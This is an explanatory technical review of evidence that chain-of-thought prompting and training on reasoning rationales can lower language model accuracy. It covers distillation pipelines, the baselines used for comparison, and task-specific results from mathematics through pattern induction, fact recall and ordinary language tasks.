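# When Rationales and Chain-of-Thought Distillation Hurt Model Performance

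## What rationales are and what they should be compared with

A rationale is written reasoning that accompanies an answer, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Since 2022, researchers have used rationales to raise language models' accuracy, mainly by prompting a model to reason in writing before it answers and by training models on reasoning that people or stronger models have written. Both practices often work, but both have also lowered accuracy in documented cases. Whether a result counts as a loss depends heavily on what it is compared with.

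### Models, prompts and training targets

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes this probability in the usual notation as $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$, where $x$ is the query, $y_{1:t-1}$ is the output so far, $y_t$ is the next token, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it, and repeats. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so written intermediate steps can change the final answer.

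A prompt influences a model's output without changing its parameters. It may contain only a question, or also an instruction and a few solved examples. Supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters, using pairs of inputs and desired outputs to raise the probability of each token in the desired output.

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines rationales as free-text reasoning steps that people or language models produce when solving problems. A rationale that a model writes before its answer is a chain of thought (CoT). In the standard example, from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. A model that answers directly writes only "11". A chain of thought first works out that two cans hold six balls, then adds five and six.

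A rationale can appear in the prompt, as reasoning inside the solved examples, or in the training target, between the question and the answer. Training on such targets is called rationale-augmented fine-tuning. CoT distillation is a form of it in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes the rationales used to train a usually smaller student.

Answer-only fine-tuning and rationale-augmented fine-tuning differ in what they ask the student to predict. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a rationale $r$, the two losses (quantities that training tries to make small) are

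$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} = -\sum \log P(y \mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\sum \log P(r, y \mid x) = -\sum \big[\log P(r \mid x) + \log P(y \mid x, r)\big]$$

The right-hand form of the second loss, which follows from the chain rule of probability, shows that the loss does not train the student to predict $y$ directly from $x$. The answer term depends on a rationale, which comes from the dataset during training but must be generated by the student at test time.

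The reasoning also tends to outweigh the answer in training. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Answer* that when the loss is averaged over tokens, a long trace contributes far more tokens than a short answer. With 300 tokens of reasoning and three of answer, about 99% of the training signal comes from the reasoning. To correct for this, their method adds a separate loss on the answer, giving it a weight of 0.15 and the loss on the full text a weight of 0.85.

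### The distillation pipeline

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) formally describes the standard three-step recipe. First, the teacher generates a rationale $\hat r$ and an answer $\hat y$ for every question in a labelled dataset. The experimenters then keep only the examples where $\hat y$ matches the known answer, and fine-tune the student on them using the rationale loss above. The student learns from the teacher's text rather than its token probabilities because proprietary models often do not expose those probabilities and different model families tokenize text differently.

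Current versions mostly add scale and more filters. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) sampled repeatedly from their teachers until an answer was correct or they reached a retry limit, and ended with about 283,000 traces from one teacher and 282,000 from another. According to *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), filters now commonly check a response's length and suitability for the student as well as its correctness.

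A correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) checked by hand the traces that had passed the answer filter on Date Understanding, a multiple-choice task, and found faulty or misleading reasoning in 28% of them. Removing the flawed traces lowered the score of a 6.7-billion-parameter student from 60.36% with all 170 traces to 54.95% with the 123 sound ones. Training on 123 traces drawn at random from the 170 gave 50.45%. Sound traces were therefore better than the same number of random ones, but using all the traces, including the flawed ones, worked best. The test set had only 111 questions, so these gaps amount to five or six questions, but a smaller student produced the same ranking with wider gaps.

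Some pipelines show the teacher the correct answer before it writes its reasoning, which produces answer-conditioned traces. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, using Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The share of traces with a correct final answer rose from 59.98% to 79.37%. They inspected a subset of the traces that differed and concluded that most of the benefit came from repaired steps, rather than from the teacher copying the answer onto the same bad reasoning.

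Results also depend on the kind of student and the kind of trace. A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token on a large body of text. An instruct model has been further trained to follow instructions. Recent instruct models often reason competently before distillation, so distillation can do more damage to their reasoning.

The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) characterises short CoT as a shallow, linear sequence of steps that rarely revisits earlier ones. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reserves the term "long CoT" for traces that, in addition to being long, explore several paths, backtrack from failed ones, and detect and correct mistakes.

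The last distinction is whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. Teacher-written traces are off-policy data and text sampled from the student is on-policy data, as *Unbiased Top-$k$ Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the terms. Off-policy training has a known weakness called exposure bias. The student is trained to continue the teacher's partial solutions but, as *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, is not trained to recover from its own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token.

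### How rationales became the default

Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved performance only in models of around 100 billion parameters. In late 2022, two groups reported that fine-tuning could extend this benefit to small models.

Ho and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 students of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on rationales from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, across 12 tasks. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student scored 5% when only prompted to think step by step, 15% after answer-only fine-tuning and 33.33% after training on rationales. With 64 different rationales sampled for each question, it reached 53.33%.

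Magister and colleagues reported that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.11% to 21.99% for T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter student taught by PaLM 540B. The conference version of the paper (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2023) also reports gains for four smaller T5 models, with the smallest model rising from 3.34% to 7.05%. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) reports gains on commonsense benchmarks for students of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

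Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that adding rationales was becoming a default step when fine-tuning smaller models. The practice has since spread to larger models. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats fine-tuning on ready-made traces as a practical way to get strong reasoning from models of around 32 billion parameters without reinforcement learning.

The results in the founding papers were more mixed than their abstracts suggest. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, the 6.7-billion-parameter student did better with answer-only fine-tuning than with single-rationale training on five of the 12 tasks, three of them arithmetic and two commonsense.

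Magister and colleagues state that CoT fine-tuning with 1,319 examples raised accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need factual knowledge, from 68.12% to 71.98%. In their results table, however, the 71.98% comes from training on 1,648 examples with the human-written rationales included in the dataset. Students trained on the teacher models' traces scored below the baseline, at 67.15% with PaLM's traces and 63.77% with GPT-3's. The test set held about 200 questions, so the PaLM student fell short by about two questions, which means little, and the GPT-3 student by about nine.

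It is unclear whether Magister and colleagues fine-tuned their baseline. They describe it in their setup as T5 XXL fine-tuned on the original answers, but in a table caption as T5 XXL without fine-tuning. The table lists a training-set size for the baseline, which suggests it was fine-tuned.

### Four comparisons

That ambiguity matters because "rationales hurt" can mean at least four things.

The natural way to test a chain-of-thought prompt is to compare it with direct answering. This comparison keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes only whether the model writes out its reasoning at test time.

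In a comparison with answer-only fine-tuning, two copies of the same student model are trained on the same questions, one with rationales and one without. If everything else matches, any difference in their performance comes from the rationales.

Comparing the distilled student with the same model before distillation shows whether training as a whole improved the student. It cannot separate the effect of the rationales from the effects of the answers, the question format or the optimiser settings.

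Comparing one kind of rationale with another, such as a shorter one or one from a different teacher, shows which works better. Both may still be worse than no training, and Kajitsuka and colleagues criticise earlier work for leaving out the untrained baseline that would reveal this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained student scores 50% when it answers directly and 46% when prompted to reason. The student scores 70% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 62% after training on a teacher's long traces, and 66% after training on short traces from the same teacher.

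| Comparison (invented numbers) | Scores | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student, reasoning against direct answering | 46 against 50 | Chain-of-thought prompting hurts |
| Long-trace student against untrained student, answering directly | 62 against 50 | Distillation adds 12 points |
| Long-trace student against answer-only student | 62 against 70 | Rationales cost 8 points |
| Long-trace student against short-trace student | 62 against 66 | Long traces cost 4 points |

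All four headlines would be accurate, and the last three describe the same trained model.

Ho and colleagues report a case of this. On CommonSenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test, their 6.7-billion-parameter student scored about 20% untrained, which is chance. It scored 56.76% after training on rationales and 76.17% after answer-only fine-tuning. The distilled student was therefore about 37 points better than the untrained one and 19 points worse than the answer-only one. The 19-point gap does not isolate the effect of the rationales, because the answer-only student also trained on more questions. The teacher's accuracy on this task was only about 60%, so the correctness filter removed roughly two in five training questions from the distilled student's data, while the answer-only student trained on all of them.

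In the same paper, fine-tuning Flan-T5, an instruct model, lowered its CommonSenseQA score by about the same amount with or without rationales. The 700-million-parameter model scored 84.03% before any task training, 66.83% after training on rationales, and 66.75% after training on answers only. Comparing the rationale-trained model only with the original would wrongly suggest that distillation caused the drop.

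The answer-only baseline can also be faulty. The plain T5 of the same size scored 54.22% with rationales and 20.88% with answers only, yet a T5 less than a third as large reached 51.60% with answers only. The 20.88% looks like the result of a failed training run, and Ho and colleagues warn that they used one fixed set of training settings for all their open-source models.

Griot and colleagues found something similar in 2026. Their answer-only version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.1% when trained with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, compared with 86.2% for the version trained on full traces. When they updated all the parameters instead, the answer-only version scored only 55.0%, and 99.9% of its outputs were cut off at the token limit. Any margin over this fully updated answer-only model is therefore partly due to its failure to stop generating text.

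To make the answer-only comparison exact, Li, Shi and colleagues define the teaching utility of a set of traces $c$, for a student $s_0$, as

$$U(c) = M(\text{Train}_{s_0}(c)) - M(\text{Train}_{s_0}(c_\varnothing))$$

where $M$ is performance on some chosen test and $c_\varnothing$ is the same data with the traces removed. The two runs must share their questions, answers, starting parameters, optimiser settings, number of updates and sampling schedule. Few published comparisons are this strict, and Li, Shi and colleagues themselves caution that their main results compare complete recipes.

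The comparison also depends on the test. In those results, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Its MuSiQue score rose from 34.2% to 56.2% with answer-only fine-tuning, but only to 42.6% when it trained on its own correct, unedited traces. The order reversed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a related benchmark absent from the training data. Answer-only fine-tuning lowered that score from 51.6% to 47.9%, while training on the traces left it nearly unchanged at 52.1%. Training on traces that another model had revised against the source passages gave better results than either method on both benchmarks, 58.4% and 68.6%, but that recipe also changed the mix of examples and the weight on the final answer.

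## Asking for reasoning in the prompt

The simplest way to get a rationale from a model is to ask for one, for example by telling it to think step by step. Many newer models also have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. In both cases, the relevant comparison is with the same model answering directly.

### How written reasoning changes an answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so when it answers directly, it can do only a limited amount before the first answer token. Writing a rationale gives the model more computation with each extra token and lets it read back its intermediate results. In the tennis-ball example, once the model has written that two cans hold six balls, it only has to add five.

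The drawback is that later tokens depend on earlier ones. A model that mistakenly writes "eight balls" will probably go on to answer 13. It may correct the mistake in a long chain of thought, but usually won't in a short one.

Whether the exchange pays off depends on how well the model would have done without it. Suppose a model is right with probability $d$ when it answers directly. When it reasons first, a share $s$ of its rationales are sound, and it is right with probability $a$ after a sound rationale and $b$ after a flawed one, where $a$ is larger than $b$. Reasoning then raises accuracy when

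$$s\,a + (1-s)\,b > d, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s > \frac{d-b}{a-b}.$$

In an invented example, $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.20. If direct answering scores 50%, reasoning helps when more than 40% of the rationales are sound. If direct answering scores 90%, more than 93% must be sound. Reasoning of the same quality can therefore help on a hard task and hurt on an easy one.

This sketch ignores any benefit from the extra computation. Wei and colleagues tested for such a benefit by prompting two Google models, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B, to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the required equation. Accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with ordinary prompting, as it was when the examples in the prompt gave the reasoning after the answer. In these models, then, the benefit came from the content of the steps, and only when the steps came before the answer.

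### Early failures

Small models in 2022 wrote too few sound rationales to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy for most models under 10 billion parameters. These models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and were weak at arithmetic. They often repeated themselves or never gave a final answer.

Wei and colleagues expected chain of thought to help most under three conditions: the task is difficult and needs several steps, the model is large, and accuracy under ordinary prompting improves little as models grow. PaLM 540B on GSM8K met all three. On the one-step problems in MAWPS, a collection of arithmetic word problems, the gains were very small or negative. PaLM 540B had little room to improve on these because it already solved at least 90% of them without chain of thought. GPT-3 also showed no consistent gain on CommonSenseQA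 or StrategyQA.

The size condition no longer holds in its original form. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 69% and Qwen's from 52% to 77%. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 9% to 85%. A model's training evidently matters as well as its size.

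Large models could also lose accuracy on reading tasks. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested four models on three sets of 250 questions. The synthetic set required the model to combine two sentences from a short passage, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle". Adversarial HotpotQA also required two facts, but surrounded them with misleading paragraphs. In E-SNLI, the model had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

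| Model | Synthetic questions | Adversarial HotpotQA | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 40.5 → 29.6 | 49.7 → 52.6 | 44.0 → 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 → 47.1 | 49.1 → 54.1 | 43.3 → 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8 → 58.5 | 53.2 → 58.2 | 56.8 → 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 → 86.9 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 69.1 → 75.6 |

Each cell shows accuracy in percent, first with plain examples in the prompt and then with examples that explain before answering. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between one set of examples and another. Two of the losses are much larger, at 10.9 points for OPT on the synthetic questions and 15 points for InstructGPT on E-SNLI. When InstructGPT answered the E-SNLI questions first and explained afterwards, it scored 59.4%, slightly more than with no explanations.

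Ye and Durrett also checked whether the explanations were true to the passage and whether they supported the answer. On a HotpotQA question about the length of a manga series, InstructGPT took the figure 64 from a sentence about a different series, used it in its explanation, and answered 64. False explanations like this usually came with wrong answers. On the synthetic questions, OPT's explanations matched the passage 77.2% of the time but supported its answer only 47.2% of the time, so it often copied true sentences and then gave an answer that did not follow from them.

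Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four models, gained on every dataset. Ye and Durrett could not say why, because OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT.

### Gains concentrate in mathematics and logic

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories combined, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

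Sprague and colleagues do not count that last difference as a gain. Reasoning uses more computation, and direct answering might do as well if given the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

Published papers may favour tasks on which a method works, but Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems. There was little or no difference on commonsense questions, language understanding and reading comprehension. MuSiQue showed no overall improvement either, even though its questions require combining several facts.

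The benefit of asking for reasoning can be narrow. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

Sprague and colleagues then split the mathematical and logical problems into planning, which turns the question into formal expressions, and execution, which solves them. Chain of thought mainly improved execution. Models did better still when they wrote only the plan and passed it to an external solver. This fits the idea that rationales mainly help by storing intermediate results, which many reading and commonsense questions don't require.

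### Tasks where deliberation also harms people

An average near zero can hide losses on particular tasks. To look for such tasks, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six from psychology on which people do worse when they deliberate or put their thinking into words. They attributed the human difficulty on three of these to language or to habits of generalisation that models probably share, and predicted that chain of thought would lower accuracy. They expected no such effect on the other three, because the human result depended on something that did not carry over to models, such as limited working memory.

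The first task was learning an artificial grammar. Each model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules, then judged whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 test strings did, and the other half had one letter changed. In the second task, each model saw a face and had to choose which of five other images showed the same person. All the faces fitted the same verbal description.

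In the third task, models learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes through the list, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's colour was unique and so predicted its label every time. A model could either use the first feature as a rule with exceptions or memorise each vehicle's label.

| Model | Grammar, accuracy | Faces, accuracy | Vehicles, passes needed |
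|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% → 64.4% | 64.0% → 51.2% | 2.9 → 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% → 62.7% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% → 67.7% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 2.3 → 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% → 62.0% | 66.0% → 54.6% | not tested |

The first figure in each cell is for direct answering and the second for chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small gain on the grammar task was not statistically significant. Every other model that Liu and colleagues tested on that task with both prompts lost accuracy, including four Llama models. The weaker ones, however, were already close to chance with direct answering.

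The vehicle task shows the problem most clearly. Answering directly, GPT-4o usually had every label right by the second or third pass. With chain of thought, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule, even though all the correct labels were in its context by then. Liu and colleagues suggest that when the model wrote out its reasoning, it relied more on the general rule than on those labels.

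On the remaining tasks, as predicted, reasoning mostly did not hurt models the way it hurts people. One task was to judge whether two statements were logically inconsistent. GPT-4o was near chance when it answered directly and reached about 94% with reasoning on two of the three sources of test sentences. On a puzzle about tilting cups of water, results with and without reasoning were statistically indistinguishable. Reasoning often helped models choose the best of four apartments from long lists of features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% when the best choice was clearest.

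Reasoning still lowered some scores. On the inconsistency task, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best direct scores and lost about five points with reasoning on those same two sources, as expected from the inequality for $s$. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse at choosing apartments, largely because it often reasoned at length without returning an answer. The 2024 text describes these three tasks as showing no harm, but the abstract of the conference version by Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) more accurately calls the effects mixed.

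Liu and colleagues picked tasks where they expected reasoning to hurt performance, so their results show that large losses occur but not how common they are in ordinary use.

### Inferring a rule from examples

The grammar task is one of many in which a model must infer a pattern from examples. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 such problems from nine datasets. Each prompt gives pairs of inputs and outputs that follow an unstated rule, with no worked reasoning, and the model must produce the output for a new input. The rule might transform a grid of symbols, translate English into an artificial language or alter a list of numbers.

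Direct answering beat chain of thought by an average of 5.1 points, or 20.4% in relative terms, which implies averages of about 30% for direct answering and 25% for chain of thought. Tree of thought, a more elaborate method that explores several lines of reasoning, did worse still, falling 9.6 points behind direct answering. On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of examples, the gap between direct answering and chain of thought grew as they added more.

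Their first explanation is that a rationale puts distance between the examples and the answer, which may make it harder for the model to continue the pattern. To test this without any reasoning content, they told six models to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. In a second test, they placed the models' own rationales before the examples, so that nothing came between the examples and the answer. This recovered much of the lost accuracy.

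Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because something in the rationales themselves was lowering accuracy. On two datasets, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning about the problem, even when the recitation was longer. Moving the rationales to the front also left accuracy below that of direct answering.

Zheng and colleagues therefore tested separately whether models could state the rule and whether they could apply the correct rule once they had it. Stating the rule was harder. On MiniSCAN, a translation task, models both stated and applied the rule correctly on only 5.3% of problems, but chain of thought gave the right answer on 16.7%, so many correct answers must have followed an incorrect statement of the rule.

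Zheng and colleagues conclude that both explicit reasoning in the rationale and implicit recognition of the pattern contribute to the answer. Direct answering uses only the implicit process. Chain of thought adds a poor explicit guess and, by lengthening the gap between the examples and the answer, weakens the implicit process that might have corrected that guess.

The distance experiments support the second half of this account well. The evidence for a separate implicit process is less direct, because a rule can be wrong in general and still give the right output for a particular input. The account also does not cover prompts whose examples include worked reasoning.

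### Recalling facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, even though such questions seem to leave nothing to work out. They tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions without access to search.

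Their main measure is pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It was higher with reasoning on for every model and both datasets. To summarise the effect in one number, they took the gain from switching reasoning on as a fraction of the score with reasoning off. Writing $g_k$ for this relative gain in pass@$k$, they averaged it over all values of $k$ up to 100, weighting each by $k$:

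$$\Omega = \frac{g_1 + 2g_2 + \dots + 100\,g_{100}}{1 + 2 + \dots + 100}$$

About half of the weight falls on values of $k$ above 70, so the number mostly measures which answers a model can reach in many attempts, while a user usually sees only one attempt. Accuracy on a single attempt also rose.

Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace. With this filler, single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so having the reasoning mode on does not explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

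In the 2022 experiment with dots, by contrast, filler made no difference. Gekhman and colleagues point out that newer models are trained to reason at length, and may have learned to use the extra tokens for computation regardless of their content. The result also conflicts less with the Shakespeare experiment than it seems to, because Zheng and colleagues' models needed to continue a pattern from examples earlier in the prompt. A factual question has no such examples for the extra tokens to separate from the answer.

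Real reasoning still did better than filler, and the extra benefit seems to come from related facts that the model states as it reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The facts helped more than filler of similar length.

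The same mechanism can do harm when the model invents the facts. On EntityQuestions, traces with only correct facts ended in a correct answer 71.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% for traces with at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared traces for the same question, but a false fact may be a symptom of an attempt that was already going wrong.

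Other work supports the idea that reasoning retrieves knowledge rather than creating it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that when models are trained to reason, reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts they have stored but cannot recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they have not stored. Models' default reasoning may also be poorly suited to recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit request to think step by step, and concluded that they do not use their best reasoning for recall unless prompted.

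### Why cross-model comparisons mislead

Gekhman and colleagues could attribute their result to reasoning because they switched it on and off within the same model. Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning model gives much weaker evidence, as a study of emotional support shows.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had language models grade conversations on a ten-point scale for qualities including restraint, meaning whether a model listens instead of rushing to give advice. The researchers first concluded that reasoning hurts, because three reasoning models scored lower than ordinary models from the same families. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 below DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 below GLM-4-9B.

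These pairs differ in more than reasoning, including how and when their developers trained them. Huang and colleagues therefore took 11 models with a reasoning switch and ran each with it on and off on 24 to 27 matched scenarios. With reasoning on, none got significantly worse and three got significantly better. The average change was +0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. The team withdrew its original claim. The test is too small to rule out a slight effect in either direction, but it rules out an average loss close to two points.

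The most widely quoted number from Liu and colleagues also fails to isolate the effect of reasoning, because it compares two different models. The 36.3-point drop on the grammar task in their abstract is the gap between OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons by default and scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o, which answered the same 440 problems directly and scored 94.0%. When GPT-4o is compared with itself on the full set, reasoning lowers its score by 23.1 points. Zheng and colleagues similarly report that long-CoT models used about 40 times as many tokens on pattern tasks without beating ordinary models that answered directly. The long-CoT models could not be tested without reasoning, so this comparison also mixes the effect of reasoning with differences between models.

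### Models that already reason

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School, 2025) found that telling a model to think step by step brings marginal gains at best if the model already reasons by default, and makes it take longer to respond. Models without built-in reasoning improved slightly on average, but their answers became more variable, and they sometimes failed questions they would otherwise have got right.

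With these models, the more useful question is how long they should reason. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work that attributes the fall to errors accumulating from step to step. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues designed tasks to produce this decline. In one group, which added irrelevant details to simple counting questions, Claude models became more distracted by the details the longer they reasoned.

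*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning went with more failures on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what other people believe or intend. Capping the number of reasoning tokens reduced those failures. This is better evidence that length itself hurts performance than the correlation alone, because hard questions also lead to longer reasoning.

The effect can also vary within one benchmark. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense puzzles, extended reasoning helped on questions about what a speaker meant, where the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some trick questions about physics and wording, where further reasoning sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer.

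When a model can use tools, reasoning can change its actions as well as its answers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with reasoning on miscalculated in its trace and never ran the code tool it used correctly with reasoning off. In other cases, the model rewrote a neutral search query around a mistaken assumption, or decided that a document was unavailable without looking for it.

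Asking for reasoning may also hurt forecasting. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that when models reasoned first, they predicted less accurately which of two research ideas would work better.

### Reaching the answer without the full chain

Even where reasoning helps, some of the text the model writes may be unnecessary. Mehrafarin and Konstas investigated this by altering the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are the lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer.

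They first had the model write a chain of thought and saved its hidden state at every token. They then asked the same question with a prompt for a direct answer, replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with one of the saved states, and let the model continue. They labelled the saved state "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Some of the recovering states came from chains that had ended in a wrong answer.

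For each question, they averaged the recovering states into $c^+$ and the failed states into $c^-$, and computed a direction

$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

Finally, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
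| Direct prompt with rotated state | 85% | 86% |

The rotated prompts produced about 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 for Llama's chains of thought and 245 for Qwen's. When a question needed calculation, the model still wrote a few short steps, so its answers were not always strictly direct.

These results do not mean that a better-worded direct prompt would beat chain of thought. The ordinary direct prompt scored 23 points below chain of thought on Llama and 25 points below on Qwen. The rotation also requires a complete chain of thought and the correct answer, since the answer determines which states count as recovering. A chain has around 200 tokens, so each question gets around 200 attempts at a given layer, and the method uses the answer key to select the successful ones. Some of the improvement may come from that selection, especially on tasks with only two possible answers.

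The ordinary direct prompt beat chain of thought on a few tasks. On Movie Recommendation, which asks for a film similar to several others, Llama scored 63% with the direct prompt and 53% with chain of thought, and Qwen scored 66% and 60%. Chain of thought also lowered both models' accuracy on Ruin Names, a task about humorous changes to the names of artists and films. Rotation raised accuracy on these tasks too, but only with a separate direction for each question. When Mehrafarin and Konstas used a single average direction for a whole task, mean accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than the unaltered direct prompt.

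## Training on rationales for ordinary language tasks

A prompted model may reason badly about a task just because it hasn't been trained to reason about it, and fine-tuning on good rationales might fix this. Zhu and colleagues tried it on ordinary language tasks as well as mathematics. On most of the language tasks, the student did better when trained on answers alone.

### Eighteen tasks, with and without rationales

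The experiment covered 18 datasets in seven categories. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, making up to ten attempts at each question, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that led to the correct answer. They went through each dataset repeatedly until they had 20,000 examples. They then fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a base model from 2023, with identical settings, one on answers with rationales and the other on answers alone.

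At test time they sampled ten outputs for each question and took the most common answer. Voting probably favours the student with rationales, because mistakes in separate chains of reasoning partly cancel out. It is also slow, and that student took about 40 seconds per question, compared with 0.12 seconds for the answer-only student.

| Category | Datasets | Accuracy with rationales, compared with answers only |
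|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP | Higher by more than 40 points on each |
| Commonsense | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CREAK, CommonSenseQA | Higher on the first three, lower on CommonSenseQA |
| Sentiment and topic | CR, SST-2, TREC, AGNews | Lower |
| Paraphrase | PAWS, QQP | Lower |
| Entailment between sentences | CommitmentBank, AdversarialNLI | Lower |
| Word meaning in context | WiC | Lower |
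| Working out what a blank refers to | Winogrande | Lower |

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Zhu and colleagues name six of the seven tasks that improved. The seventh must be CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims about people and things, because they group it with GSM8K and ARC in a later experiment. The fall on CommonSenseQA agrees with Ho and colleagues' earlier result on the same test.

The size of the harm varied across the 11 tasks. The loss was only 0.2 points on CR, a set of product reviews, but 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Zhu and colleagues then searched over learning rates and training lengths for three tasks. With the best settings, the QQP loss shrank to 4.7 points and the CR loss grew to 0.6, while the GSM8K gain stayed at 50.9. About half of the QQP loss therefore came from the training settings, and better settings might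 also reduce some of the losses on the other tasks.

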